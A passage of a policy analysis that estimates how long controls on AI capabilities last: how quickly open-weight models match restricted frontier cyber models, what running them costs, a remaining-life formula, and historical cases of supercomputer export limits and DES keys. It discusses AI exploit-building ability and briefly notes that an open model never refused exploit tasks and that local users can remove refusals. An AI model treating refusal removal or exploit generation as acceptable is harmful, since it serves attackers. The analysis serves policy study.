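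OpenAI therefore caught up on this test in about three months, half the shortest time Anthropic had expected. The restriction was still useful, because OpenAI also limited who could use the relevant abilities. The best open model was still far behind in July. On AISI's 32-step network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The version of Mythos Preview given to partners finished all 32 steps in six of ten runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

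GLM-5.3 may have narrowed the gap, but the claim Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* comes from Z.ai itself. SC Media lists two similar claims, from 360 Security Technology in China and Sakana AI in Japan. Both companies combine several AI agents or models, and neither claim can replace an independent test.

### How a sudden jump changes the forecast

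Adding the cyber lag of 4 to 7 months to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement suggests that an open equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. This assumes that the model was on the frontier's trend, but on Epoch AI's cyber index it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

If open models keep following the old trend, they first have to make up those seven months:

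7 months ahead of trend + 4 to 7 months of lag = 11 to 14 months

That would put an open-weight equivalent between March and June 2027. Using the full 3-to-13-month interval widens the range to November 2026 through December 2027.

The earlier dates are more plausible if Mythos Preview marked the start of a faster trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could handle doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the 4.7-month trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, and it warned that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump. OpenAI soon passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which is some evidence of a faster trend among the leading developers, but much weaker evidence about developers who publish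 their weights and usually have less compute.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

Some critics thought there was little to protect. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, gave several models the snippets of code containing flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, all eight models he tested on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system found it. One of them was gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied widely on a harder flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. The larger gpt-oss-120b found the flaw and suggested a nearly correct fix, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe.

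Fort concludes that many cheap models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one excellent model that has to guess where to look. If he is right, restricting Mythos Preview could not have kept outsiders from finding flaws, because they already had models that could.

But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. *Will It Mythos?*, by a software developer who publishes as swelljoe (2026), presents a small test built around this difference, using nine flaws that Mythos had found. Several models can identify each flaw when told where to look and what to look for, but the test measures whether a model can find them without that help.

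False alarms are the other difficulty. Fort later gave the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Only gpt-oss-120b and, to a limited extent, Qwen3 32B recognised it as safe. In every run, gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 reported flaws that no longer existed. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that caught all ten but flagged half of the safe functions would produce about 5,000 alarms, of which only one in 500 would be real. Fort replies that the false alarms confirm his view that the system for checking results matters more than the model.

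An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and the evidence that open-weight models lag is much stronger here. On ExploitBench, where the model is given the flaw, GLM-5.2's score was well under half of Mythos Preview's. The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37% at detecting one common type of flaw, on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms. The test was a single run on one dataset, so the two-point difference means little. But Semgrep had access to Mythos and could compare, and its co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits.

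The two skills also help each other. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. It is less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But in curl, a heavily checked software library that other AI tools had already searched, the model found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

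The restriction therefore needs a separate expiry date for each skill. It had little flaw-finding ability left to withhold when it began, but in July 2026 it was still denying users of open models a real ability to build exploits.

### Private tests and unreleased models

Most lag estimates use public tests, and developers can tune their models to these. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how large the difference can be:

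| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. The tasks differ, so tuning for the public test may not explain the whole difference. But Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming, and CAISI's private test put it significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Tuning may also partly explain why CAISI's overall lag for GLM-5.2 is six months, while the Artificial Analysis index gives only 3.4. Developers could also tune models for the tests in CAISI's cyber scale, because those tests are public.

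Unreleased models also make the true lag longer than the measured one. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public scores, and leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons. An open model may therefore match the best public model while a better one already exists inside a company. For a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, the lag should start when the approved group gets access, because that is when the defenders' head start begins.

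A different error makes the lag look too long. Most comparisons give each model simple tools, but a user can add better ones. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.5 inside a system that picked out the relevant parts of a program, the model scored 61% on the company's detection test, far above any model tested without that system. Someone who builds such a system around an open model may not have to wait for the next open model.

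The lag also depends on a few companies' decisions to publish. In the spring and summer of 2026, nearly all of the leading open models came from Chinese developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 shows that even a company that normally publishes its weights may hesitate when a model is good at hacking. If these companies stopped publishing, the measured lag would not predict future lags, and the control would last until someone could train or steal an equivalent. But one company that keeps publishing is enough to keep the lag short, so an estimate should not depend on all of them stopping.

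Once weights are public, the developer's safeguards offer little protection. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused tasks that involved building exploits. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also remove its refusals.

### The cost of running published weights

A published model is useful only to someone who can run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are made for data centres. It used a version compressed to one byte per parameter and checked that the compression did not noticeably reduce performance.

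Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which would just fit into the combined memory of eight H200s. Eight B300s would leave plenty of room for long tasks. Renting them at the November 2026 price of $10.85 per chip-hour would cost about $87 an hour, or $62,000 for a month of continuous use. The criminal group with $5 million could pay for that month with little more than 1% of its budget. The price is a real obstacle for an individual, though a commercial service that hosts the model will usually be much cheaper for occasional use.

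AISI compared such prices directly. It used the rates that the developers advertised, although it ran the open models through other providers:

| Model | 100 million tokens on a simulated network |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

The open models were also cheaper on short tasks that both models in a comparison always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A user who waits for open weights therefore pays less and faces fewer restrictions, and can spend the savings on more attempts.

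Hosted services can still refuse or report a customer, but a model that runs on a home computer has no such check. A control meant to stop individuals may therefore depend on how soon the capability reaches consumer chips. Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of that delay. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 144.9 on the Capabilities Index, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier, in April 2025.

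That is a delay of about ten months, compared with the four to six months for open models of any size. The estimate comes from one model and has a wide margin of error, and compressing the weights that far reduces quality somewhat, so the true figure could be several months shorter or longer. Small models may also take longer to match the frontier at hard, specialised work than on a general index. For a control aimed at individuals without rented hardware, ten months is a reasonable first figure, but the estimate should then be based on testing small models at the task itself.

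## Calculating the remaining life of a control

The remaining life of a control is the time until a particular actor can obtain the capability it protects. For an actor who has to train a model, this time depends on how far the cost of training exceeds the actor's budget today and how fast that gap is closing.

### Deriving the formula

Let *C* be the cost of the capability today and *B* the actor's budget. Three yearly factors close the gap between them: the catch-up rate *s*, the hardware gain *h* (how many times more computation a dollar buys after a year) and the budget growth *g*. After *t* years:

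cost = *C* / (*s* × *h*)ᵗ

budget = *B* × *g*ᵗ

The actor can pay for the training run once the two are equal, which happens when

(*s* × *h* × *g*)ᵗ = *C* / *B*

Solving for *t* with natural logarithms (ln), and adding the time *L* that the actor needs to organise the project and train the model, gives

remaining life = ln(*C* / *B*) / ln(*s* × *h* × *g*) + *L*

If the actor can already afford the run, the first term is zero and only *L* remains. If the three factors multiply to 1 or less, the gap never closes.

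*C* and *B* have to cover the same expenses. If *C* is the chip rental for the final run, *B* is only the money the actor has left for that run after paying for staff, data and experiments.

A rate taken from prices also needs care, because it includes savings from cheaper chips. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. Using 3.2 for *s* and then multiplying by *h* would count the savings from cheaper chips twice.

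The formula leaves out the cost of running the finished model, which hardly matters for some attacks. Aaron Scher of MIRI cites a study in which language models developed software exploits for about $24 per success.

### A $100 million capability and a $1 million budget

Suppose a capability costs $100 million in chip rental today, and an actor has $1 million for the run and no prospect of more. Assume that hardware improves 1.4 times a year, slightly less than Epoch AI's trend. At a tenfold catch-up rate, the wait is

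ln(100) / ln(10 × 1.4 × 1) = 4.61 / 2.64 ≈ 1.7 years

before adding any time to organise and train. Other rates and starting costs give:

| Catch-up rate per year | Wait if the capability costs $50 million today | $100 million | $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.8 years | 4.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 3× | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 10× | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 20× | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
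| 50× | 0.9 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The catch-up rate matters much more than the starting cost. At the tenfold rate, doubling the cost adds only about three months to the control's life, while slowing the rate to twofold adds 2.7 years. For the control to last 4.5 years at the tenfold rate, the capability would have to cost about $134 billion today. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on estimating the catch-up rate and accept a rough figure for the cost.

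Hardware matters even less, at least when software improves quickly. Moving from one end to the other of Epoch AI's range for hardware progress changes the tenfold result by about six weeks. In April, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported a jump in rents of about 48%. A jump of that size would delay the actor by less than two months at the tenfold rate, but by four and a half months at the twofold rate.

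### From a range of rates to a probability

Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI, which has a median of 10 and an 80% interval of 2 to 50, indicates how likely each of the five rates in the table is. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, fits these numbers well because 10 is five times 2 and 50 is five times 10.

The probability that the actor can afford the run within two years follows in five steps:

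1. On the logarithmic scale, the upper end of the interval is ln(50) − ln(10) = 1.61 above the median.
2. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. One standard deviation is therefore 1.61 / 1.28 = 1.26.
3. The cost has to fall 100-fold in two years, or tenfold a year. Hardware provides 1.4 of that, so software has to provide at least 10 / 1.4 = 7.1.
4. A rate of 7.1 is (ln(7.1) − ln(10)) / 1.26 = −0.27 standard deviations from the median.
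5. About 61% of a bell curve lies above that point.

For a deadline of *T* years, the rate in step 3 becomes 100^(1/*T*) / 1.4. The last column below repeats the calculation with the estimate in MIRI's summary of Scher's work, which has a median of 20 and an 80% interval of 2 to 200:

| Affordable within | Catch-up rate required | Probability, Ho's estimate | Probability, Scher's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
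| 1 year | 71× | 6% | 24% |
| 2 years | 7.1× | 61% | 72% |
| 3 years | 3.3× | 81% | 84% |
| 5 years | 1.8× | 91% | 91% |

The two estimates differ most about the first year, so which one is right matters a lot to a government that needs a control to hold for twelve months. A government planning for five years can expect the control to fail under either estimate.

The time needed to organise and train also matters most at short deadlines. If the actor needs six months after the run becomes affordable, the chance of finishing within a year on Ho's estimate drops to almost nothing. The chance of finishing within two years falls from 61% to 37%, and within three years from 81% to 74%. An actor who hires people and prepares data in advance can avoid most of this delay.

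These percentages are only as reliable as the judgement behind them. The lognormal curve also assigns a 3% probability to catch-up rates below 1, which would mean that the required compute was rising. Developers can still use the old methods, so it makes more sense to treat those cases as no software progress. Cheaper chips alone would then close the gap in almost 14 years.

### The earliest route decides

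So far the actor has had only one way to get the capability, but a control ends for that actor as soon as any route succeeds:

expiry = the earliest of retraining, open release, distillation and theft

Open-weight models have recently matched closed models' cyber capabilities after 4 to 7 months. If that happens again, the actor in the example can download an equivalent model more than a year before they can afford to train one. Refining the retraining estimate from 1.7 years to 1.6 or 1.9 would then not change the control's remaining life. The lag starts when the closed model is released, so the time left is the lag minus the months that have already passed.

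Distillation is best treated as a discount on retraining. If it cuts the compute fivefold, the cost in the example falls to $20 million and the wait to a little under 14 months. The chance that the run becomes affordable within a year rises from 6% to 39%. Only an actor who can collect enough of the stronger model's answers can use distillation.

No trend predicts when a model's weights will be stolen. The chance of theft depends on who is trying and how well the developer protects the weights. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A theft might end the control for only some actors. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop stolen weights from spreading beyond a small group, though it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy.

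To combine the routes, multiply the chances that each one fails. Suppose that a company has withheld its model, so distillation is impossible, and that within a year there is a 75% chance of an open equivalent and a 5% chance of theft. Both figures are invented. With the 6% chance of retraining, the probability that the control has expired after a year is

1 − (0.25 × 0.95 × 0.94) ≈ 78%

The calculation gives 76% if it leaves out retraining and 11% if it leaves out open release. In this case, nearly all of the uncertainty worth reducing is about what other developers will publish.

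The multiplication assumes that the routes are independent, but they are not, because rapid software progress would make both retraining and an open equivalent more likely. When routes tend to succeed together, the true figure lies between the largest single probability, here 75%, and the result of the multiplication. Retraining with and without distillation should count as one route, because anyone who can afford the full run can also afford the cheaper one with distillation.

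A control can have a short life even if each route to defeating it is slow. If four independent routes each have a 50% chance of succeeding within two years, the control has only a one-in-sixteen chance of lasting that long.

### Three actors and the same capability

At the late-2026 price of $2.95 per H100-hour, $100 million buys about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. How long this cost keeps the capability from an actor varies widely.

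A state that wants to secretly train a model forbidden by a treaty is limited by the number of chips it can hide, not by money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a state could probably conceal a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, because 5,000 H100s use only about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. At the useful speed assumed earlier, they would take about 290 days to complete the run.

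The state would finish sooner if it waited. After three months at the tenfold rate, the run would need 56% as much compute, so the state could spend those months preparing and finish in a little over eight months in total. In general, when compute needs fall by a factor of *s* a year, delaying a run saves time if the run would otherwise last longer than 1 / ln(*s*) years, which is about five months at the tenfold rate and eleven at threefold.

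Suppose a company needs six months to organise and train, and has a budget of $20 million for the final training run that grows 1.5-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, which is also about 1.5-fold a year.

The small criminal group with $5 million had $1.25 million left for its final run. Its budget doesn't grow, and it needs a year to organise and train once it can afford the compute.

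| Actor | Remaining life at 2× | At 10× | At 50× | At 10×, with a fivefold saving from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with 5,000 hidden chips | 11 months | 8 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Funded company | 19 months | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Small group | 63 months | 32 months | 24 months | 25 months |

The state's figures hardly depend on the catch-up rate, because the state already has almost enough compute and mainly needs time. The small group's figures range from two years to more than five, so an estimate for such a group should give the range, not just the middle figure. An open release after 4 to 7 months would come before most of the dates in the table and would bring the small group's dates forward by at least 17 months.

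Inspectors face the same calculation as the state, but with the opposite aim. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, training the model two years later would have taken only about 1,000. If it fell tenfold each year, training would have taken 100, far fewer than the state could hide.

### A fixed line of 10²⁵ FLOP

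Budgets and chip prices don't affect a legal threshold written in FLOP, so the formula becomes shorter. If the capability takes *F* operations today, it falls below the European line after

ln(*F* / 10²⁵) / ln(*s*)

For the same capability, with *F* at 5 × 10²⁵, reaching the line would take about 28 months at the twofold rate, eight months at tenfold and five months at fiftyfold. Under Ho's distribution, the chance of this happening is 23% within six months, 71% within a year and 88% within two years. A fivefold saving from distillation would bring the capability down to the line immediately.

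Scher tested this version of the formula on Alibaba's Qwen models. At a 60-fold rate, matching Qwen2.5-72B with the compute of Qwen3-30B-A3B should take 7.1 months, and the newer model did so after about seven and a half. Ho's central rate would have given 12.5 months, so a well-placed developer can reach the same result five months earlier than a central estimate suggests.

A fixed line lasts longer for capabilities that don't exist yet. If frontier training runs keep growing at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI measures, a capability that appears a year from now could take five times as much compute. It would start at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and need almost 17 months to fall below the line at the tenfold rate, instead of eight. The same threshold can therefore stop covering one capability while it still covers another.

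### Errors to look for in an estimate

**Mixing catch-up with frontier progress.** The rate is probably the wrong one if its source leaves out distilled models or covers only pre-training. Using a rate of 3 instead of 10 in the first example would increase the control's calculated life from 1.7 years to 3.2.

The opposite mistake is to include the leaders' growing budgets in *g*, which should cover only the budget of the actor trying to catch up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) includes both because it estimates how far behind a poor developer will be. It compares a model built with a constant $1,000 with one whose compute grows 3.6-fold a year, while algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year. The leader's advantage in loss grows at first, then shrinks because extra compute brings diminishing returns. For a control on a capability that already exists, the leader's 3.6-fold growth is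 irrelevant. Including it in the first example would wrongly shorten the wait from 21 months to 14.

A forecast may extrapolate too far if it runs for more years than the data cover or if its rate is based on only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits its direct lines to as few as three models. Scher's line for a score of 10 is also based on three models, and when he removed one at a time, the yearly rate ranged from 1.15-fold to about ten-million-fold.

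Cost reductions from different years may also apply to different abilities. If training a model in mathematics becomes ten times cheaper one year and training it in programming becomes ten times cheaper the next, neither has become a hundred times cheaper. Multiplying the two reductions will underestimate the control's remaining life.

The formula ignores any minimum compute need, so it will eventually bring any capability within any budget. At the tenfold rate, the $100 million capability would cost less than one dollar after seven years, which is hard to believe. A simple check is to calculate the size of the final run in FLOP and ask whether anyone has obtained a comparable ability from a run that small.

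Nobody knows the minimum compute that most capabilities require, but this minimum can make the wait much longer. For an individual with $1,000, the formula gives a wait of 4.4 years. If software could never cut the compute to less than a hundredth of today's amount, the rest of the fall in cost would have to come from cheaper chips, and the wait would be more than 20 years. The same minimum would not change the result for the actor with $1 million, who can afford the run before software reaches it.

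It is a mistake to assume that the actor already has the know-how, as an estimate does if it sets *L* to zero or gives a newcomer the best methods in the field from the first day. Pilz and colleagues point out that efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies.

One way to correct for this is to assume that the actor's methods are a certain time behind. At the tenfold rate, an actor who is one year behind needs ten times as much compute. That adds about ten and a half months to the wait in the first example, rather than a full year, because chips also get cheaper during the wait. The correction is too large for someone who can follow a good published recipe.

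**Ignoring faster research by AI systems.** A constant rate assumes that research will continue at its recent pace. If AI systems take over more of the research, *s* will rise. As a test, suppose that the time software takes to cut compute tenfold halves every year. The wait in the first example falls from 21 months to 14 if the rate starts at tenfold a year, and from 3.2 years to 1.8 if it starts at threefold a year. Longer estimates shrink the most because research has more time to accelerate.

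*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such a period, in which better AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. It sets the time between two capability milestones at 18 months for a developer working at full speed. The stock of computing hardware keeps growing even if developers pause, so they reach each later level with more compute than they would have had without the pause. An estimate for a treaty should therefore account for this growth while the treaty is in force. Barnett adds that limits on human researchers would slow algorithmic progress much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

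Researchers disagree about how strong this acceleration would be. In the usual model, research by AI can keep accelerating by itself if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of software, and existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho suspects that the need for larger training runs would hold progress back, but he still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software by five orders of magnitude in a year. At that speed, the 100-fold gap in the first example would close in less than five months.

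## Testing the method on earlier limits on computing

Governments limited access to computing power long before they worried about AI, and two cases show how long fixed limits lasted and how well people predicted their end. One is the American export limit on supercomputers, which the government raised almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002. The other is the length of encryption keys. A key protects a message only as long as an attacker cannot afford to try every possible key.

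### The supercomputer limits, 1991 to 2006

For most of the Cold War, the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. Personal computers made this impractical because many companies around the world sold millions of them, and in 1985 the government lifted its controls on the first models. It kept its controls on supercomputers, which came almost entirely from the United States and Japan. In June 1991 the two countries agreed to require security safeguards for exports of any machine above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

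The table follows that limit up to the point where the measure changed. The figures up to 1994 come from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the government, and the later ones come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
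| June 1991 (agreed) | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7× |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7× |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 1.8× |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | 1.6× |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | 2.2× |
| February 2006 | New measure | – |

From 1996 the rules treated countries differently, and the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia, China and India. Limits for military buyers there were lower (2,000 MTOPS from 1996 and 6,500 under the 1999 change) until the government dropped the distinction in 2000. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. It counts only certain high-precision operations, so the limits before and after 2006 cannot be compared directly.

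The limit rose about 1.9-fold a year on average, but very unevenly. It stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, and then the government announced five increases in two and a half years. These dates show when officials acted, which could be long after a limit had become outdated. In February 1993, an employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to lift the limit because her company's workstations already exceeded it. The first increase came a year later.

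### Finding a range in which a control can work

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining over the limit with a test that anyone could repeat. They started from three premises: some uses that matter for national security must require very fast computers, some hostile countries must be able to pursue those uses, and those computers must have features that make them possible to control.

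The premises lead to two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer contain or that the countries of concern already have. The researchers judged what governments could contain by factors such as a machine's size, the number sold, the variety of sellers and how easily a buyer could add processors. The upper bound is the lowest speed, above the lower bound, that any of the feared uses requires. The researchers asked people who did such work which was the smallest machine they could manage with, then looked up its rating.

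A limit can work only if it falls between the lower and upper bounds. If it is below the lower bound, it covers machines that buyers can get anyway. If it is above the upper bound, it lets through a machine that is good enough for at least one feared use.

In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of research and development uses started at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. This still left a narrow workable range.

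Both ends of that range were moving. The study expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Better algorithms also tended to reduce the speed a given use required, much as they now reduce the compute needed for an AI capability.

Going from 4,500 to 16,000 MTOPS in four and a half years is a rise of about 1.33-fold a year. The time until the lower bound reached the first group of uses was therefore

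ln(7,000 / 4,500) / ln(1.33) ≈ 1.5 years

or around the start of 1997. It would reach the second group in spring 1998. This is the remaining-life calculation in another form, with a gap between two speeds in place of a gap between a cost and a budget.

### After uncontrollable computers caught up

Once the lower bound passes what a use requires, an export control can no longer deny anyone the hardware for that use. A higher limit may still protect more demanding uses, but Goodman and colleagues suspected that most national security uses were already possible on uncontrollable machines, or would be before 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, which was designed on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer.

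The study recommended a review at least once a year, but the government didn't follow that advice. It set the civilian limit at 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996, at the top of the workable range, and left it there until 1999. If the study's forecast was right, the limit had a useful life of about a year and was then too low to enforce for more than two years. By the same test, the 2,000-MTOPS limit for military buyers was too low from the start.

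By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary buyer could get the speed that had marked the start of both groups of military uses nine years earlier.

The controls stayed in force after much of the case for them had gone. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending them, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant parts of that law. A control can therefore remain in force for years after it has stopped working, so the date of its repeal is poor evidence of when it stopped working.

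Some machines also reached the wrong buyers while they were still scarce, which no trend in chip speed could have predicted. GAO (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, mentions 17 computers sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

### What the auditors criticised

GAO doubted that the lower bound was as high as officials believed. In September 1998, *Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, by the official in charge of export controls, gave rapid technical progress as the reason for loosening them. That same month, GAO's *Export Controls* testimony reported that countries such as Russia and China could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The two claims are partly about different things, because a computer can be hard to control if American companies sell it through thousands of dealers, even if no foreign company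 makes one.

The 1997 law required the President to justify each increase in the control threshold by reporting on foreign supply, all the military uses of the newly decontrolled computers, and the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS failed on all three.

The failure on supply is the most useful one here because someone checked the forecast. The President's report predicted that by early 2002 ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors and a speed of about 190,000 MTOPS. In May only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others planned theirs for 2003 or later, and some had no plans for one. The forecast came from computer makers who wanted the limit raised. The Commerce Department had done no formal study of foreign supply because, its officials said,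 industry had made its case informally.

Officials also disagreed about whether buyers could get the same power by linking smaller machines. The State Department argued that they could, and that control was therefore no longer possible. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that linked machines were not comparable to a single fast one. Goodman and colleagues had given linked machines little attention, although they called for more study of them.

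Critics also said that MTOPS no longer described what a computer could do. It measured theoretical speed, but not how fast a machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. As McLoughlin and Fergusson note, the law never defined "widely available" or "controllable", so two honest officials could look at the same market and disagree about whether the limit had expired.

### The 56-bit key and the machine that broke it

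The United States adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. It uses 56-bit keys, so there are 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) possible keys. Researchers never published a way to find the right key much faster than trying them one by one, so how long DES stayed secure depended almost entirely on the price of computation.

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, American officials claimed that breaking one message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. The group built a machine to prove them wrong. The machine took less than a year to build and cost under $250,000. In July 1998 it found a key in 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys a second.

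The machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys; an average search would have taken almost five days. Most of the money went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus, so a second machine would have been much cheaper. In January 1999 the same machine and a worldwide network of computers found another key in under 23 hours (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1999).

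Computers across the Internet had already broken DES in public before the foundation did, finding a key in 1997 after a search of about four months. That was 20 years after DES became a standard, but DES may have failed earlier, because a wealthy government could have built a machine like the foundation's and kept it secret. In 1977, researchers had proposed a $20 million machine to search for DES keys. They later corrected their estimate to $50 million and two days per key, using 1980 technology.

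### Lenstra and Verheul's expiry dates for keys

The cryptographers Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, published in 2001, worked out how long a key of any length would stay safe. They needed a starting point that people could relate to, and assumed that DES was good enough for business use until 1982. From then on, the amount of computation an attacker can afford grows for two reasons:

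- A dollar buys twice as much computation every 18 months.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years, roughly like the American economy.

Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a key has to gain one bit every time an attacker's means double. For ordinary secret keys like those of DES, the safe length in year *y* is

56 + (*y* − 1982) × (1 / 1.5 + 1 / 10) bits

which adds one bit about every 16 months. For 2020 the result is 85.1, so the key needs 86 bits. Turned round, the formula gives the year in which a key of *k* bits expires:

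1982 + (*k* − 56) / 0.767

By this standard, a 64-bit key therefore became too weak in 1992. In December 1998, the Wassenaar Arrangement still allowed companies to export mass-market encryption without a licence only if the key was no longer than 64 bits, so the rule exempted only keys that were already too weak.

Better algorithms matter for RSA, a different kind of encryption that an attacker breaks by finding the two prime factors of a large number. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better factoring methods would halve the work every 18 months, roughly the rate of the previous 25 years. They started from a 512-bit RSA key that researchers had broken in 1999.

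Their method uses almost the same terms as the remaining-life formula, ln(*C* / *B*) / ln(*s* × *h* × *g*) + *L*. Expressed as yearly factors, the two compare as follows:

| | DES-type keys | RSA keys | AI capability in the $100 million example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods (*s*) | 1.0 | 1.59 | 10 |
| Cheaper hardware (*h*) | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.4 |
| Budget growth (*g*) | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.0 |
| All three together | 1.7 | 2.7 | 14 |
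| Time to close a 100-fold gap | 8.7 years | 4.6 years | 1.7 years |

Lenstra and Verheul do not include a term for *L*, the time an attacker needs to organise, which was just under a year for the 1998 machine. Leaving it out makes keys look slightly weaker than they are. They chose to err in this direction throughout, because a key that is a few bits too long does little harm. Someone who relies on an AI control has the same reason to prefer to underestimate its useful life.

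### How well the key formula predicted real machines

Lenstra and Verheul checked their hardware assumption against two later designs. They scaled the $50 million machine of 1980 down to a budget of $1 million, projected it forward to 1993, and estimated a search time of about six hours. A detailed design that Michael Wiener published that year needed 3.5 hours, so the prediction was off by less than a factor of two over 13 years.

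The prediction for 1998 was much worse. They put the cost of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine at $130,000, and the formula gives 4.6 hours for a machine at that price. The real machine took 112 hours on average, 24 times as long. At one doubling every 18 months, that is an error of almost seven years.

They attribute the gap to the project's small size, saying that at this scale doubling the budget would have quadrupled the speed. If that had held up to $1 million, it would explain about a factor of eight and leave a factor of three unexplained. The official claims that the foundation set out to refute were wrong in the opposite direction. For AI, the gap is a reason not to scale a cost measured on large projects down to a small group's budget.

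### Where the comparison with AI fails

Progress was fairly steady in both older cases. When Lenstra and Verheul replaced their 1999 factoring record with one from 1988 or 1994, the recommended RSA key lengths hardly changed. By contrast, removing a single model from Scher's trend line for GPT-4's level could move the yearly rate from about 8 to 33. Compounded over two years, the low and high ends of Ho's range for the catch-up rate give results that differ by a factor of 625.

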